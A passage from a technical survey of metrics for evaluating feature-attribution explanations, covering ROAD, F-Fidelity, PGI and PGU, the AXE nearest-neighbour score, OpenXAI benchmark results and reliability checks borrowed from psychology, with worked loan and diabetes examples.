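Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, keeps the original model and estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours, adding a little noise to make the pattern of removal hard to detect. It needs up to 99% less computation than ROAR. However, blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, so it still favours compact regions. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD applies only to images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

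Cohen and colleagues remove the 10% to 50% of the image that an explanation ranks highest, then use an image generator to fill the gap with content from the classifier's second most likely class. If a classifier labels a picture "cat", with "dog" as the runner-up, the generator tries to turn the removed region into part of a dog. The explanation gets credit only if the prediction changes to "dog". A change to an unrelated class, which often happens when pixels are blurred or deleted, doesn't count. This test separated real explanations from random ones much better than the older tests did. It also changed which explainer ranked first on convolutional networks, from SmoothGrad in the older tests to Grad-CAM or FullGrad.

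The method only works for classes the generator can draw, so Cohen and colleagues leave out images whose runner-up class it can't. The generator can also succeed by adding a whole new object when the gap is large, so they stop at 50%. They also cite a closer match with human preferences, but this is evidence of plausibility, and the better separation from random maps is a stronger argument for the method.

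For tabular data, the evaluator can replace a feature's value with values from similar cases. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a version of this method for computing Shapley values that would also work in a perturbation test. To remove a patient's body-mass index, the evaluator finds the training patients who are most similar on all the other measurements and uses their body-mass indexes instead. The altered record is then at least close to a real patient's. Sarpong and Commey warn that any such method adds another model, which someone must also validate.

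Another approach is to get the model used to missing features. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) briefly retrain a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed limit. They then test an explanation by removing a random selection of its highest-ranked features, staying within the same limit. For example, suppose the limit is 10% of a 1,000-pixel image and an explanation marks 400 pixels as important. An evaluator who planned to remove half of those 400 could remove only 100 instead of 200. Because the training removals are random, the copy can't learn to infer the class from the pattern of features an explainer removes, and the same copy can be used to test every explainer. However, the copy may use features differently from the original model.

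*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this last problem by training a language model with randomly hidden words before anyone uses it, so the metric tests the same model that people use. The extra training did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. This is probably the cleanest fix for anyone who controls the training, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it.

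With large language models, the test may also remove more text for some explainers than for others. Some recent metrics treat each word's importance, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. An explainer that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text, and the output stays closer to the original. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that on film reviews, random importances kept 80 words on average, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients kept about 20. On a version of sufficiency where higher is better, the random importances scored 0.132 and both explainers scored less than 0.09.

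Huang and Chan correct this by raising every importance in an explanation to the same power, chosen so that every explainer keeps the same expected share of words. For instance, importances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the share to about 36% without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve. With this control, random importances had the worst average sufficiency score for both language models they tested.

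On the matching comprehensiveness score, though, random importances still do better than at least two of the eight real methods on each model. The control equalizes the amount of text removed, but the test still removes a word by setting its internal representation to zero. Huang and Chan note that the resulting inputs may not resemble natural text.

### Features that stand in for one another

More realistic replacements can make it harder to detect the effect of a feature that duplicates another. In the example with kilograms and pounds, suppose the evaluator replaces x₁ with values from patients who have the same x₂. Those patients also have the same x₁, so the replacement changes nothing. x₁ then appears to have no effect, even when the model is f(x) = x₁.

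The same thing can happen with unrelated features when either one is enough to produce the prediction, as with "dreadful" and "boring" in the film review. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone who has a past bankruptcy *or* a missed payment, and ignores whether they own a car. If an applicant has a bankruptcy, a missed payment and a car, removing any one of these leaves the rejection unchanged. PGI at k = 1 is therefore 0 whichever of them an explanation ranks first, so a feature the model uses gets the same score as one it ignores.

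The table shows PGI and PGU for three rankings when the evaluator removes features by switching them from "yes" to "no". The output is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise.

| Ranking | PGI, k = 1 | PGI, k = 2 | PGU, k = 1 | PGU, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, missed payment, car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bankruptcy, car, missed payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, bankruptcy, missed payment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

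Each metric detects something that the other doesn't. PGU at k = 1 exposes the ranking that puts the car first, because PGU removes the bankruptcy and the missed payment together. PGI at k = 2 identifies the ranking that puts both features the model uses at the top. Averaging PGI over all k doesn't distinguish the last two rankings, since both score 1/3.

The sign of this problem is a pair of features that have a large effect when removed together but little or no effect when removed separately. An evaluator can find such pairs by removing features two at a time, which takes 28 tests for eight features but 1,225 for 50. Starting with every feature removed and restoring each one by itself takes fewer tests. Restoring only the bankruptcy or only the missed payment changes the output from 0 to 1, while restoring only the car does nothing. This check misses features that have an effect only in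 combination, so evaluators still need removal tests as well.

ROAR has the same problem with redundant features. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until all the features in a redundant set have been removed, and they recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

However, a score of 0 is the right answer to some questions. Clearing up the missed payment would not get the loan approved, so 0 is correct for that feature if this is what the applicant wants to know. It would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the model ignores missed payments.

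### Scores that favour explainers built the same way

Rawal and colleagues have a more fundamental objection, which is that a sensitivity metric may just reward explainers that make the same assumptions as the metric. They treat an explanation as a forecast. For an input x and a nearby point n, the importances I predict that the model's output at n will be

m(x) + I · (n − x),

where m is the model. The metric compares this forecast with the real output m(n) and averages the error over a neighbourhood of artificial points around x. Now define a new explainer that returns whichever importances make this error smallest. No other explainer can beat it, because its definition and the metric are the same formula.

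According to Rawal and colleagues, several familiar explainers are already of this kind. With squared error, the best explanation depends on the neighbourhood as follows:

| Neighbourhood | Explainer with the best score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around the input | LIME |
| Gaussian noise whose width shrinks to zero | Gradient |
| Copies of the input with some features set to their averages, with suitable weights | SHAP |

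(For SHAP, this holds after multiplying each rate by the feature's distance from its average.) The winning method's score is then not independent evidence that its explanations are good.

The argument is sound for metrics that compare a predicted change with an observed one. Infidelity is the clearest case, and Yeh and colleagues' proofs about which explanation minimises it lead to much the same conclusion. But Rawal and colleagues are wrong to extend the argument to PGI, which they describe as interchangeable with LIME except that it uses absolute instead of squared error. PGI doesn't predict a change, because it uses the explanation only to choose which k features receive the noise. Shanklin and colleagues likewise classify infidelity as a test of whether importances predict changes in output, and PGI as a test of whether disturbing the chosen features changes the output.

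For PGI, then, only the ranking could be circular. It is circular for a linear model with equal noise on every feature, because LIME with that noise returns the model's weights and PGI favours the ranking by weight. With a curved model, LIME can produce a ranking that scores poorly on PGI, even when both use the same neighbourhood. For example, suppose f(x) = x₁² + 0.1x₂, the input is (0, 0), and the noise has standard deviation 1. The curve in x₁ is symmetrical, so the best straight line through it is flat, and LIME returns (0, 0.1). This explanation has the lowest possible infidelity for that noise, as Rawal and colleagues say. But it ranks x₂ first, which gives a PGI of only 0.08 at k = 1. Ranking x₁ first would give a PGI of 1, more than 12 times as high.

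The gradient at this input is also (0, 0.1). Its feature ranking gets the better PGI only when the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.08, because the curve has little effect at that scale.

Rawal and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with the idea that PGI mainly favors LIME and similar methods. When they ran seven explainers on four of OpenXAI's datasets, the random explainer ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU. A metric strongly biased toward LIME or the gradient should have ranked random explanations near the bottom. The noise settings, which Rawal and colleagues also mention, seem a likelier cause.

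PGI can still be circular in a more direct way. An explainer could try many sets of features, measure how far each one moves the output, and return the set with the largest effect. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* discusses an explainer of this type, which searches for the ranking of words with the best faithfulness score. This is fine if the user wants to know which features have the largest effect under that perturbation. But a high score on the same metric shows only that the search worked, and a fair comparison with other explainers needs a perturbation that the search did not use.

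## Scoring by how well the named features predict the output

A good explanation of a model should help someone predict what the model will do. A score based on this idea doesn't need a reference explanation or altered inputs, because the evaluator can check each prediction against the model's output on a real case. Rawal and colleagues built such a score, AXE ("ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation"), motivated by studies in which people tried to predict a model's output using explanations.

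### Whether explanations help people predict a model

In one of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and showed each person 15 images in three sets of five, along with the model's prediction for every image. Most groups also saw explanations. After each set, participants predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations.

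How much the explanations helped depended on the task. One model told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow. In the last round, people who had seen no explanations correctly predicted its output 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, an explainer for image networks. Explanations also helped somewhat with a model that classified leaves. None of the six explainers helped with a model that confused two kinds of fox. Scores on the deletion metric did not predict which explainers would be useful, and some of the explainers that scored best were among the least useful to people.

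Other studies found even less benefit. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 undergraduates. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, from about 71%, on a model that predicted income from tabular data, but it had no clear effect on a model that classified film reviews. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the text and watch the prediction and explanation change. They still did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't improve their accuracy even for linear models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the explanations that language models write of their own answers.

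These studies are a good reason to measure whether explanations help people predict a model's output rather than assume it. Both Colin and colleagues and Hase and Bansal hid the explanations of the test cases, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted probability that nearly gives the answer away. An explainer that only encoded the model's prediction would let people guess perfectly without learning anything about the model.

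### How AXE works

AXE replaces the person with a nearest-neighbour vote. Its two settings are n, the number of top features to use, and k, the number of neighbours (for PGI, k was the number of features). The model must give a yes/no output.

1. Run the model on every row of a dataset and record its predictions.
2. For the case being explained, take the n features with the largest importances, ignoring sign.
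3. Find the k rows closest to the case on those n features alone.
4. Let the model's predictions for those k rows vote.
5. Check whether the vote matches the model's prediction for the case.
6. Repeat for every case, each with its own explanation. The score is the share of matches.

The vote uses the model's predictions, not the true labels, so a good explanation should also recover the model's mistakes. To avoid choosing n, the evaluator can repeat the procedure for every n and average the scores.

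For the diabetes patient whose explanations contradicted one another, Rawal and colleagues used four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. All four scores are multiples of one fifth, so the score for a single case is presumably the share of neighbours that match the model's prediction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would then differ by only one neighbour. The scores also don't show whether the patient's body-mass index counted for or against diabetes, which is where those two explanations disagreed. AXE discards signs in step 2, so reversing every sign in an explanation would leave its score unchanged.

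To see what AXE rewards, suppose the lender in the loan example approves anyone with a score above 0, the four features are independent and normally distributed, and the dataset is large enough to contain many close neighbours of the applicant. The applicant scored 0.70 and was approved. The table shows the share of neighbours who were also approved.

| Top features used (n) | Coefficient explanation | Contribution explanation |
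|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With one or two features, the contribution explanation scores higher, because knowing that someone is two standard deviations above average on feature 3 reveals more about their result than knowing that they are almost average on feature 1. With three features, it scores lower, because it leaves out feature 1, which has the largest weight and varies freely among the neighbours. The two explanations' average scores are nearly equal. If the evaluator counts only whether the majority vote is right, both explanations get perfect scores at every n.

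### The four-cluster example

Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with the four clusters described earlier, which sit at the corners of a square and hold 5,000 points each. The model outputs 1 when x₁ is positive, and they again explain its output at the centre of the upper-right cluster.

The right explanation ranks x₁ first. The nearest points on x₁ come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so AXE is about 1.0. The wrong explanation ranks x₂ first. The nearest points on x₂ come from the two upper clusters, where the model outputs 1 in one and 0 in the other, so AXE is about 0.5. The right explanation scored higher for every k tested, up to 10,000, which is half the data. PGI stays at zero for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to cross the boundary at x₁ = 0.

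The example exposes a small flaw in the published algorithm, which leaves the explained case in the dataset. On continuous features, a case is its own nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 every explanation gets a perfect score. With k = 5, the wrong explanation gets one guaranteed correct vote and four that are each right half the time, so the majority is correct with probability 11/16 (0.69) instead of 0.5. With k = 9, the probability is still 0.64. Removing the explained case before the vote fixes this.

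### Models built to hide a protected feature

The main experiment tests whether AXE can catch a misleading explanation. Rawal and colleagues took models that decide real cases solely by a protected feature such as gender or race. The models had been altered to behave differently on artificial inputs, so that LIME or SHAP would rank a harmless decoy feature first. The researchers then wrote explanations by hand. Some correctly put the protected feature first, and others put a decoy or another feature first. A metric passed a comparison if it scored the correct explanations above those that put a decoy first.

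The ten comparisons used three datasets, one about credit and two about criminal justice. PGI failed three comparisons, PGU failed seven and AXE failed none. In one credit comparison, PGI was 0.148 for the decoy and 0.032 for the protected feature.

| Dataset | AXE, protected feature first | AXE, decoy first | AXE, another feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62 |
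| COMPAS | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |

PGI and PGU failed because, like the explainers, they run the model on artificial inputs, which is where its behaviour had been altered. AXE never runs the model on such inputs, so it cannot be fooled this way. Its perfect record is limited evidence, though, because when a model uses only one feature, cases that match on that feature nearly always get the same output. The correct explanation was therefore bound to score close to 1. A model that combines several features would be a harder test.

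The decoys' scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 also need a baseline. Rawal and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of an uninformative explanation, but this holds only if the model's outputs are evenly split. If a model gives the same output to 75% of people, guessing that output every time scores 0.75, and so does a vote among many neighbours on an irrelevant feature. Rawal and colleagues don't report how the outputs were split, so a decoy's 0.76 could be no better than guessing the more common output. They also don't explain why the decoys scored about 0.2 higher than other features on COMPAS.

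Anyone who uses AXE should report the share of the more common output next to the score. Alternatively, they could calculate accuracy separately for each of the two outputs and average the results, so that always guessing the more common output scores 0.5. The algorithm allows this because its last step can use any performance measure.

### Unused features that score well

AXE measures whether a feature is informative about the model's output, but a feature can be informative without the model using it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, and both features are standard normal. If their correlation is 0.99, x₂ has the same sign as x₁ in 95.5% of cases, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.96 with many neighbours, close to the correct explanation's 1.0. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the two explanations would score the same. With a correlation of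 0.8, ranking x₂ first still scores 0.80, more than the decoys scored in the experiment.

Features that matter only in combination cause the opposite error. If a model outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise, a point's neighbours on either feature alone are evenly split between the two outputs. Each feature scores 0.5 alone (n = 1), the same as an irrelevant feature, but the two score 1.0 together (n = 2), so it helps to try several values of n.

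Rawal and colleagues criticised sensitivity metrics because one can define an explainer that maximises them by construction, but the same is true of AXE. An explainer could try every set of n features for each case and return whichever set makes the neighbours vote for the model's output. Suppose a model uses one of ten features, its outputs are evenly split, and the other nine features are unrelated to the output or to each other. For each case, each unused feature has about an even chance of producing the right vote, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 0.998. The explainer could therefore score 0.998 at n = 1 without ever naming the feature that the model uses.

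This works because the explainer has access to the model's prediction before it chooses the features, and AXE then scores that choice on the same case. The user studies prevented this leak by hiding explanations during the test. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in L2X, an explainer that learns to select features while a second network learns to predict the label from the selection. Together, the two networks identified 96% of handwritten digits from a single pixel of each. One pixel cannot show which digit it belongs to, but the explainer had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it selected.

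Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating network on inputs with randomly hidden features so that it cannot learn the explainer's code. This only partly solved the problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected ten words from each film review by how typical they were of the predicted label. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, although the selection method used nothing from the model except its predicted labels. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli et al. (2024) later proved that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR reliably ranks explanations that contain no such code above those that do, and proposed STRIPE-X as a replacement.

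AXE's vote has no trained network that could learn a code, so a trick like L2X's would not work on it directly. But an explainer could still search for neighbours that happen to vote for the right output, which doesn't require a code. AXE is therefore safer for comparing explainers that nobody designed or tuned to score well on it.

### Equally accurate models

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a follow-up from January 2026, applies AXE to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that fit the same data about equally well while using different features. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should help people choose among these models. A metric should therefore favour different explanations for two models that reach similar predictions by different mechanisms, but the same explanation if the models use the same mechanism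 on real data and differ only on artificial inputs.

The paper presents the ten comparisons from 2025 again, with no new experiment. It treats the altered models as members of a Rashomon set because their predictions are similar to those of the original discriminatory model. AXE favours the protected feature for all of them, which meets the second requirement.

AXE cannot meet the first requirement when the models agree on every case in the dataset. It uses only the data, the explanation and the model's predictions, so any given explanation gets the same score for both models. For example, suppose one lender's model uses gender and another uses the applicant's title, "Mr" or "Ms", and the two features always match. If the models make the same predictions, AXE gives an explanation that names gender the same score for both.

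The paper's claim that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions" is too strong. AXE can show that a protected feature predicts the model's decisions, which is a useful warning sign. To find out whether the model uses that feature or a proxy for it, the evaluator has to change one without changing the other, which again requires off-manifold inputs.

Models that agree on most cases are also hard to tell apart with AXE. The paper criticises the agreement metrics for favouring the same explanation for linear models with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). Suppose both models output 1 when the weighted sum is positive, and the features are independent and standard normal. With many neighbours, ranking x₁ first for every input scores 0.87 on the first model and 0.83 on the second, while ranking x₂ first scores 0.63 and 0.67. AXE's scores differ between the models,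 but the same ranking scores higher on both.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, published in September, use more of the explanation and keep the test cases separate. Their method judges an explainer as a whole:

1. Run the explainer on a sample of training cases.
2. For each feature, plot its importance in each case against its value. Average the importances within 20 bins, join the averages into a curve, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.
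3. For a new case, read each feature's curve at that case's value, add up the readings, and add the model's average output.
4. Compare these sums with the model's actual outputs on all the new cases, using R². This is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

For the lender's model, the contributions of feature 1 lie on the line 0.8x₁, and the other features give similar lines. Adding these lines rebuilds the model exactly, so R² is 1. Unconverted coefficients would give an R² of 0. Feature 1, for example, has an importance of 0.8 for every applicant, so its curve is flat and the shift reduces it to zero. Selbæk and Hammer therefore multiply each LIME coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean before step 2. Unlike AXE, the method penalises wrong signs and sizes.

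The study tested SHAP and LIME along with two explainers that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average output when a feature is set to each value in turn and the other features keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in the feature. The study used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of model, with 20 random splits into training and test data. The table gives the average R² on the real datasets.

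| | SHAP | ALE | PDP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves added up as they are | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| Curves reweighted to fit the model | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.762 |
| Values shuffled within each curve | −0.416 | −0.741 | −0.654 | −0.218 |

Shuffling the values makes the predictions worse than guessing the average (last row), so the score depends on the content of the explanations. Most of LIME's deficit comes from scale, as the second row shows. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients, and multiplying each curve by a suitable constant recovers much of the loss.

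Selbæk and Hammer also built curves without explanations, by averaging the model's outputs in each bin. After reweighting, these curves reached an R² of 0.781. They write that this control scores worse than every explanation method, but its score is higher than LIME's 0.762 and only 0.042 below SHAP's. A high R² after reweighting is therefore weak evidence that the explanations contributed much.

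SHAP's lead depends on the features being correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no sum of one-feature functions approximates the model better than the sum of the PDP curves. SHAP did slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated.

Because the method adds up one curve per feature, it cannot capture interactions. For f(x) = x₁x₂ with independent features that average zero, SHAP correctly attributes half of the product to each feature. But at any value of x₁, the positive and negative products cancel, so both curves are flat and R² is 0. Selbæk and Hammer recommend reporting the share of the model's variation that a sum of curves could capture, so that readers can tell whether a low score comes from a poor explanation or from strong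 interactions in the model. But when features are correlated, their estimate of this share is no longer an upper limit, and nearly half of the SHAP, ALE and LIME results on real data exceeded it.

Near-copies of a feature also remain a problem. If f(x) = x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁, an explainer that wrongly assigns the whole contribution to x₂ still gets an R² of 0.98.

Selbæk and Hammer then tested whether their score could detect damaged explanations. They added noise to the curves or shuffled them, and counted how often a metric ranked the intact version higher. Their score did so 96.7% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, a perturbation metric much like Sensitivity-n, did so 98.0% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Infidelity ranked the shuffled explanation above the intact one in about 65% of cases, probably because shuffling preserves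 the sizes of the effects. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the test may favour their score, which is computed from the same curves that the test damages.

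## Testing the metrics against one another and against known cases

For most models nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers usually can't test a metric directly by checking that it gives that explanation the best score. They rely on weaker tests instead. They score random explanations alongside real ones, or damage good explanations by known amounts and see whether the score falls. They also check whether different metrics rank the same explanations alike. A metric that fails one of these tests isn't necessarily bad, and agreement between metrics can be misleading, as results from the OpenXAI benchmark show.

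### OpenXAI's results on home-equity loans

Agarwal and colleagues scored six explainers and a random baseline on HELOC, a 23-feature dataset of home-equity credit applications. The model was a logistic regression that predicts whether the applicant will repay within two years, and its coefficients were the reference. The table gives averages over 1,000 test cases.

| Explainer | Rank correlation | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
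|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

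The gradient also scores 1.000 on the other three agreement metrics. It seems to rank first on two unrelated kinds of test, one that compares explanations with a reference and one that perturbs the model's inputs.

The two tests are not independent here. The coefficient reference and PGI with small noise both give high scores to rankings close to the ranking by weight, which the gradient of a logistic regression reproduces exactly. SHAP scores poorly on both because it returns contributions, so its two low scores are not separate evidence that it is unfaithful.

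PGU also adds almost no information, so all eight metrics in effect measure the same thing. For a linear model, the squares of PGI and PGU have a fixed sum at each k. This nearly holds for the averages in the table, where the sum is 0.0111 for the gradient, 0.0112 for SHAP and 0.0111 for random explanations.

Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score only because Agarwal and colleagues switched off its final step, which multiplies by each feature's difference from the baseline. With that step and a baseline of zero, it would have ranked the features by weight times value, as Gradient × Input does, and had the same rank correlation of 0.291.

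SHAP probably scores so close to Gradient × Input for a similar reason. Agarwal and colleagues used the KernelSHAP implementation in the software library Captum, which uses a baseline of zero by default, and they list no other baseline among their settings. With a zero baseline, SHAP also returns roughly weight times value.

The perturbation scores don't always favour the gradient. On a neural network trained on German Credit, another lending dataset, Gradient × Input had a PGI of 0.065 and SHAP 0.063, compared with 0.056 for the gradient. Many of that model's inputs are yes/no columns, which the test flips rather than adding noise to them. Flipping a feature is more like replacing it than nudging it, which may be why the two contribution methods scored higher.

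### Random explanations

A random explanation contains no information about the model, so a useful metric should score it below explanations that contain some. The evaluator needs to average over many random explanations, since any one of them may be right by luck. With four features, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the ranking by weight.

On HELOC, the random explainer has the worst PGI score, but only narrowly. SHAP's score is about a sixth of the way from the random explainer's to the gradient's. Random explanations score higher than SHAP on rank agreement, at 0.046 against 0.029. The result is worse on Give Me Some Credit, a ten-feature dataset about financial distress, where random explanations beat SHAP on four of the six agreement metrics, including feature agreement (0.197 against 0.140).

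SHAP's explanations of that model could score worse than random ones even if they were correct. Agarwal and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1. If a few people have enormous debts, almost everyone else ends up near 0 on the debt feature, so it contributes little to their predictions even if its weight is large. A correct list of contributions would then tend to rank the features with the largest weights near the bottom, and a random list would match the weights better. When a real explainer loses to a random one, the evaluator should first check whether the metric and the explainer measure the same thing.

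Rawal and colleagues also used the random explainer as a simple check on nine metrics: the six agreement metrics, PGI, PGU and their own AXE. They used the OpenXAI package to run seven explainers, including the random one, on four datasets with two kinds of model. The agreement metrics differed considerably from one another, while AXE gave broadly similar results with 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours. They report that none of the eight older metrics reliably separated random explanations from real ones, and that PGI and PGU ranked the random ones "particularly well".

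This is hard to reconcile with the scores that Agarwal and colleagues published for the same package. They tested eight datasets with two models each, and the random explainer had the lowest PGI in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was a neural network trained on income data, where random explanations scored 0.069 and SHAP scored 0.068, each with a standard error of 0.003.

Rawal and colleagues don't discuss the conflict, and they plot their results without giving the values, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely cause is the range of k, the number of top features. Rawal and colleagues average over every possible k, while the scores from Agarwal and colleagues seem to cover only small values. If Agarwal and colleagues had used every k, random explanations would have had about the same PGI as PGU, because adding noise to a random set of features is no different from adding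 it to the random remainder. On HELOC, random explanations have a PGI of 0.039 and a PGU of 0.098, a ratio of 0.40. Averaging over k = 1 to 6 should give about 0.41.

The range of k matters because the scores of all rankings converge as k grows. Over small k, random explanations on HELOC score about half as much as the gradient. Over all k, they would score about 0.07, and the maximum possible score would be about 0.105. Differences in the noise could then more easily change the order of the explainers.

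The way the results are presented may also contribute. Rawal and colleagues convert each metric's results to z-scores, which give an explainer's distance from the average explainer in standard deviations. Converting the PGI column for HELOC this way gives a score of 0.9 to each of the four explainers that return slopes, −1.0 to SHAP and −1.4 to the random explainer. Random explanations still rank last, but they appear close to two real explainers.

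None of this fully explains how random explanations could rank *well*. The published numbers support only the narrower conclusion that PGI clearly separates random explanations from slopes but barely from contributions. Since the result seems to change with the settings, evaluators should include random explanations in their own runs rather than rely on either paper's finding.

### Explanations damaged by known amounts

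A finer test than using random explanations is to start with explanations known to be good and gradually make them worse. Barr and colleagues did this with a logistic regression on 1,000 artificial cases with 24 features. They began with each case's correct contributions, the weights times the feature values, and shuffled a growing share of these explanations among the cases, so that more and more cases had another case's explanation. A good metric should fall steadily as the shuffled share rises from none to all.

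Of the three metrics, only the area under the ablation curve changed steadily as more of the explanations were shuffled. This metric tracks the model's performance as the evaluator perturbs features from most to least important. The bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shapes of sets of explanations, hardly changed until more than half the explanations were shuffled. The prediction gap on important feature perturbation (PGI) went up and down.

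PGI fails because, in a linear model, it does not depend on the applicant's values. Shuffling explanations among applicants therefore shuffles the PGI scores without changing their average.

The two loan applicants from earlier show this. The first applicant's contributions are (0.08, 0.12, 0.60, −0.10), so the top two features are 3 and 2. The second applicant's are (1.20, 0.30, 0.06, 0.10), so the top two are 1 and 2. The table shows what happens if the lender gives each applicant the other's explanation.

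| Test with k = 2 | Own explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|
| PGI, first applicant | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| PGI, second applicant | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| **Average PGI** | **0.067** | **0.067** |
| Fall after replacing by averages, first applicant | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Fall after replacing by averages, second applicant | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| **Average fall** | **1.11** | **0.28** |

The mistake doesn't change PGI at all, while the replacement test's score falls by three quarters. Barr and colleagues measured changes in a probability, and the same noise changes a probability more in borderline cases than in clear ones. That would make the average drift a little, in no particular direction, as explanations move between borderline and clear cases, which fits the irregular curve they found.

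The bottleneck distance has a similar weakness. Shuffling keeps the same collection of explanations and changes only which prediction each one is paired with.

Shuffling tests whether a metric's score gets worse when explanations are assigned to the wrong cases. If the good explanations had been the coefficients rather than the contributions, shuffling would have changed nothing, because the coefficients are the same for every case. Testing for other faults requires damaging the explanations in other ways. For example, an evaluator who cares about signs could flip a growing share of them. PGI would fail that test too, because it ignores signs.

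Results on simple models also may not carry over to complicated ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) initially tried to test metrics on artificial images for which they could work out the correct explanation. They could do this only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble their later results with larger models.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

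Tomsett and colleagues borrowed the distinction between validity and reliability from psychological testing. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives consistent results. It is hard to check whether a metric is valid without correct explanations to compare against, but its reliability can be checked without them, and an unreliable metric can't be valid.

In their analogy, the neural network is the person taking the tests, each explainer is a test, and each image is an examiner who administers all of them. The metric marks the answers. This gives three checks:

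- **Inter-rater reliability:** whether the metric ranks the explainers in the same order on every image. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.
- **Inter-method reliability:** whether images that score high with one explainer also score high with the others, measured by Spearman's rank correlation.
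- **Internal consistency:** whether different metrics give similar scores to the same explainer's output across images, again measured by Spearman's correlation.

They applied the checks to a network that classified small photographs into ten categories with 86% accuracy. The explanations came from four explainers and an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. The edge detector is a harder test than random importances because its output looks like a real explanation.

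One of the metrics was the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the evaluator removes pixels, starting with either the most or the least important. The other was the correlation between each pixel's importance and the change in output when that pixel alone is altered. Tomsett and colleagues altered pixels by setting them to either the dataset's average or a random colour. They found that the scores varied widely between images and depended on such details, that the metrics could be unreliable for individual explanations, and that they did not measure the same underlying quality. Sarpong and Commey write that, in practice, the explainer that one metric ranks highest is often the one that another ranks lowest.

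A metric can have perfect inter-rater reliability and still measure the wrong thing. For the lender's linear model, PGI with small noise never scores the contribution explanation above the coefficient explanation for any applicant. The deletion test, which replaces features with their averages in order of signed importance, never scores the coefficient explanation above the contribution explanation. Apart from ties, each metric ranks the two explanations the same way for every applicant, but the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. A sound metric can also have low reliability, because one explainer may describe the model better than another on some inputs and worse on others.

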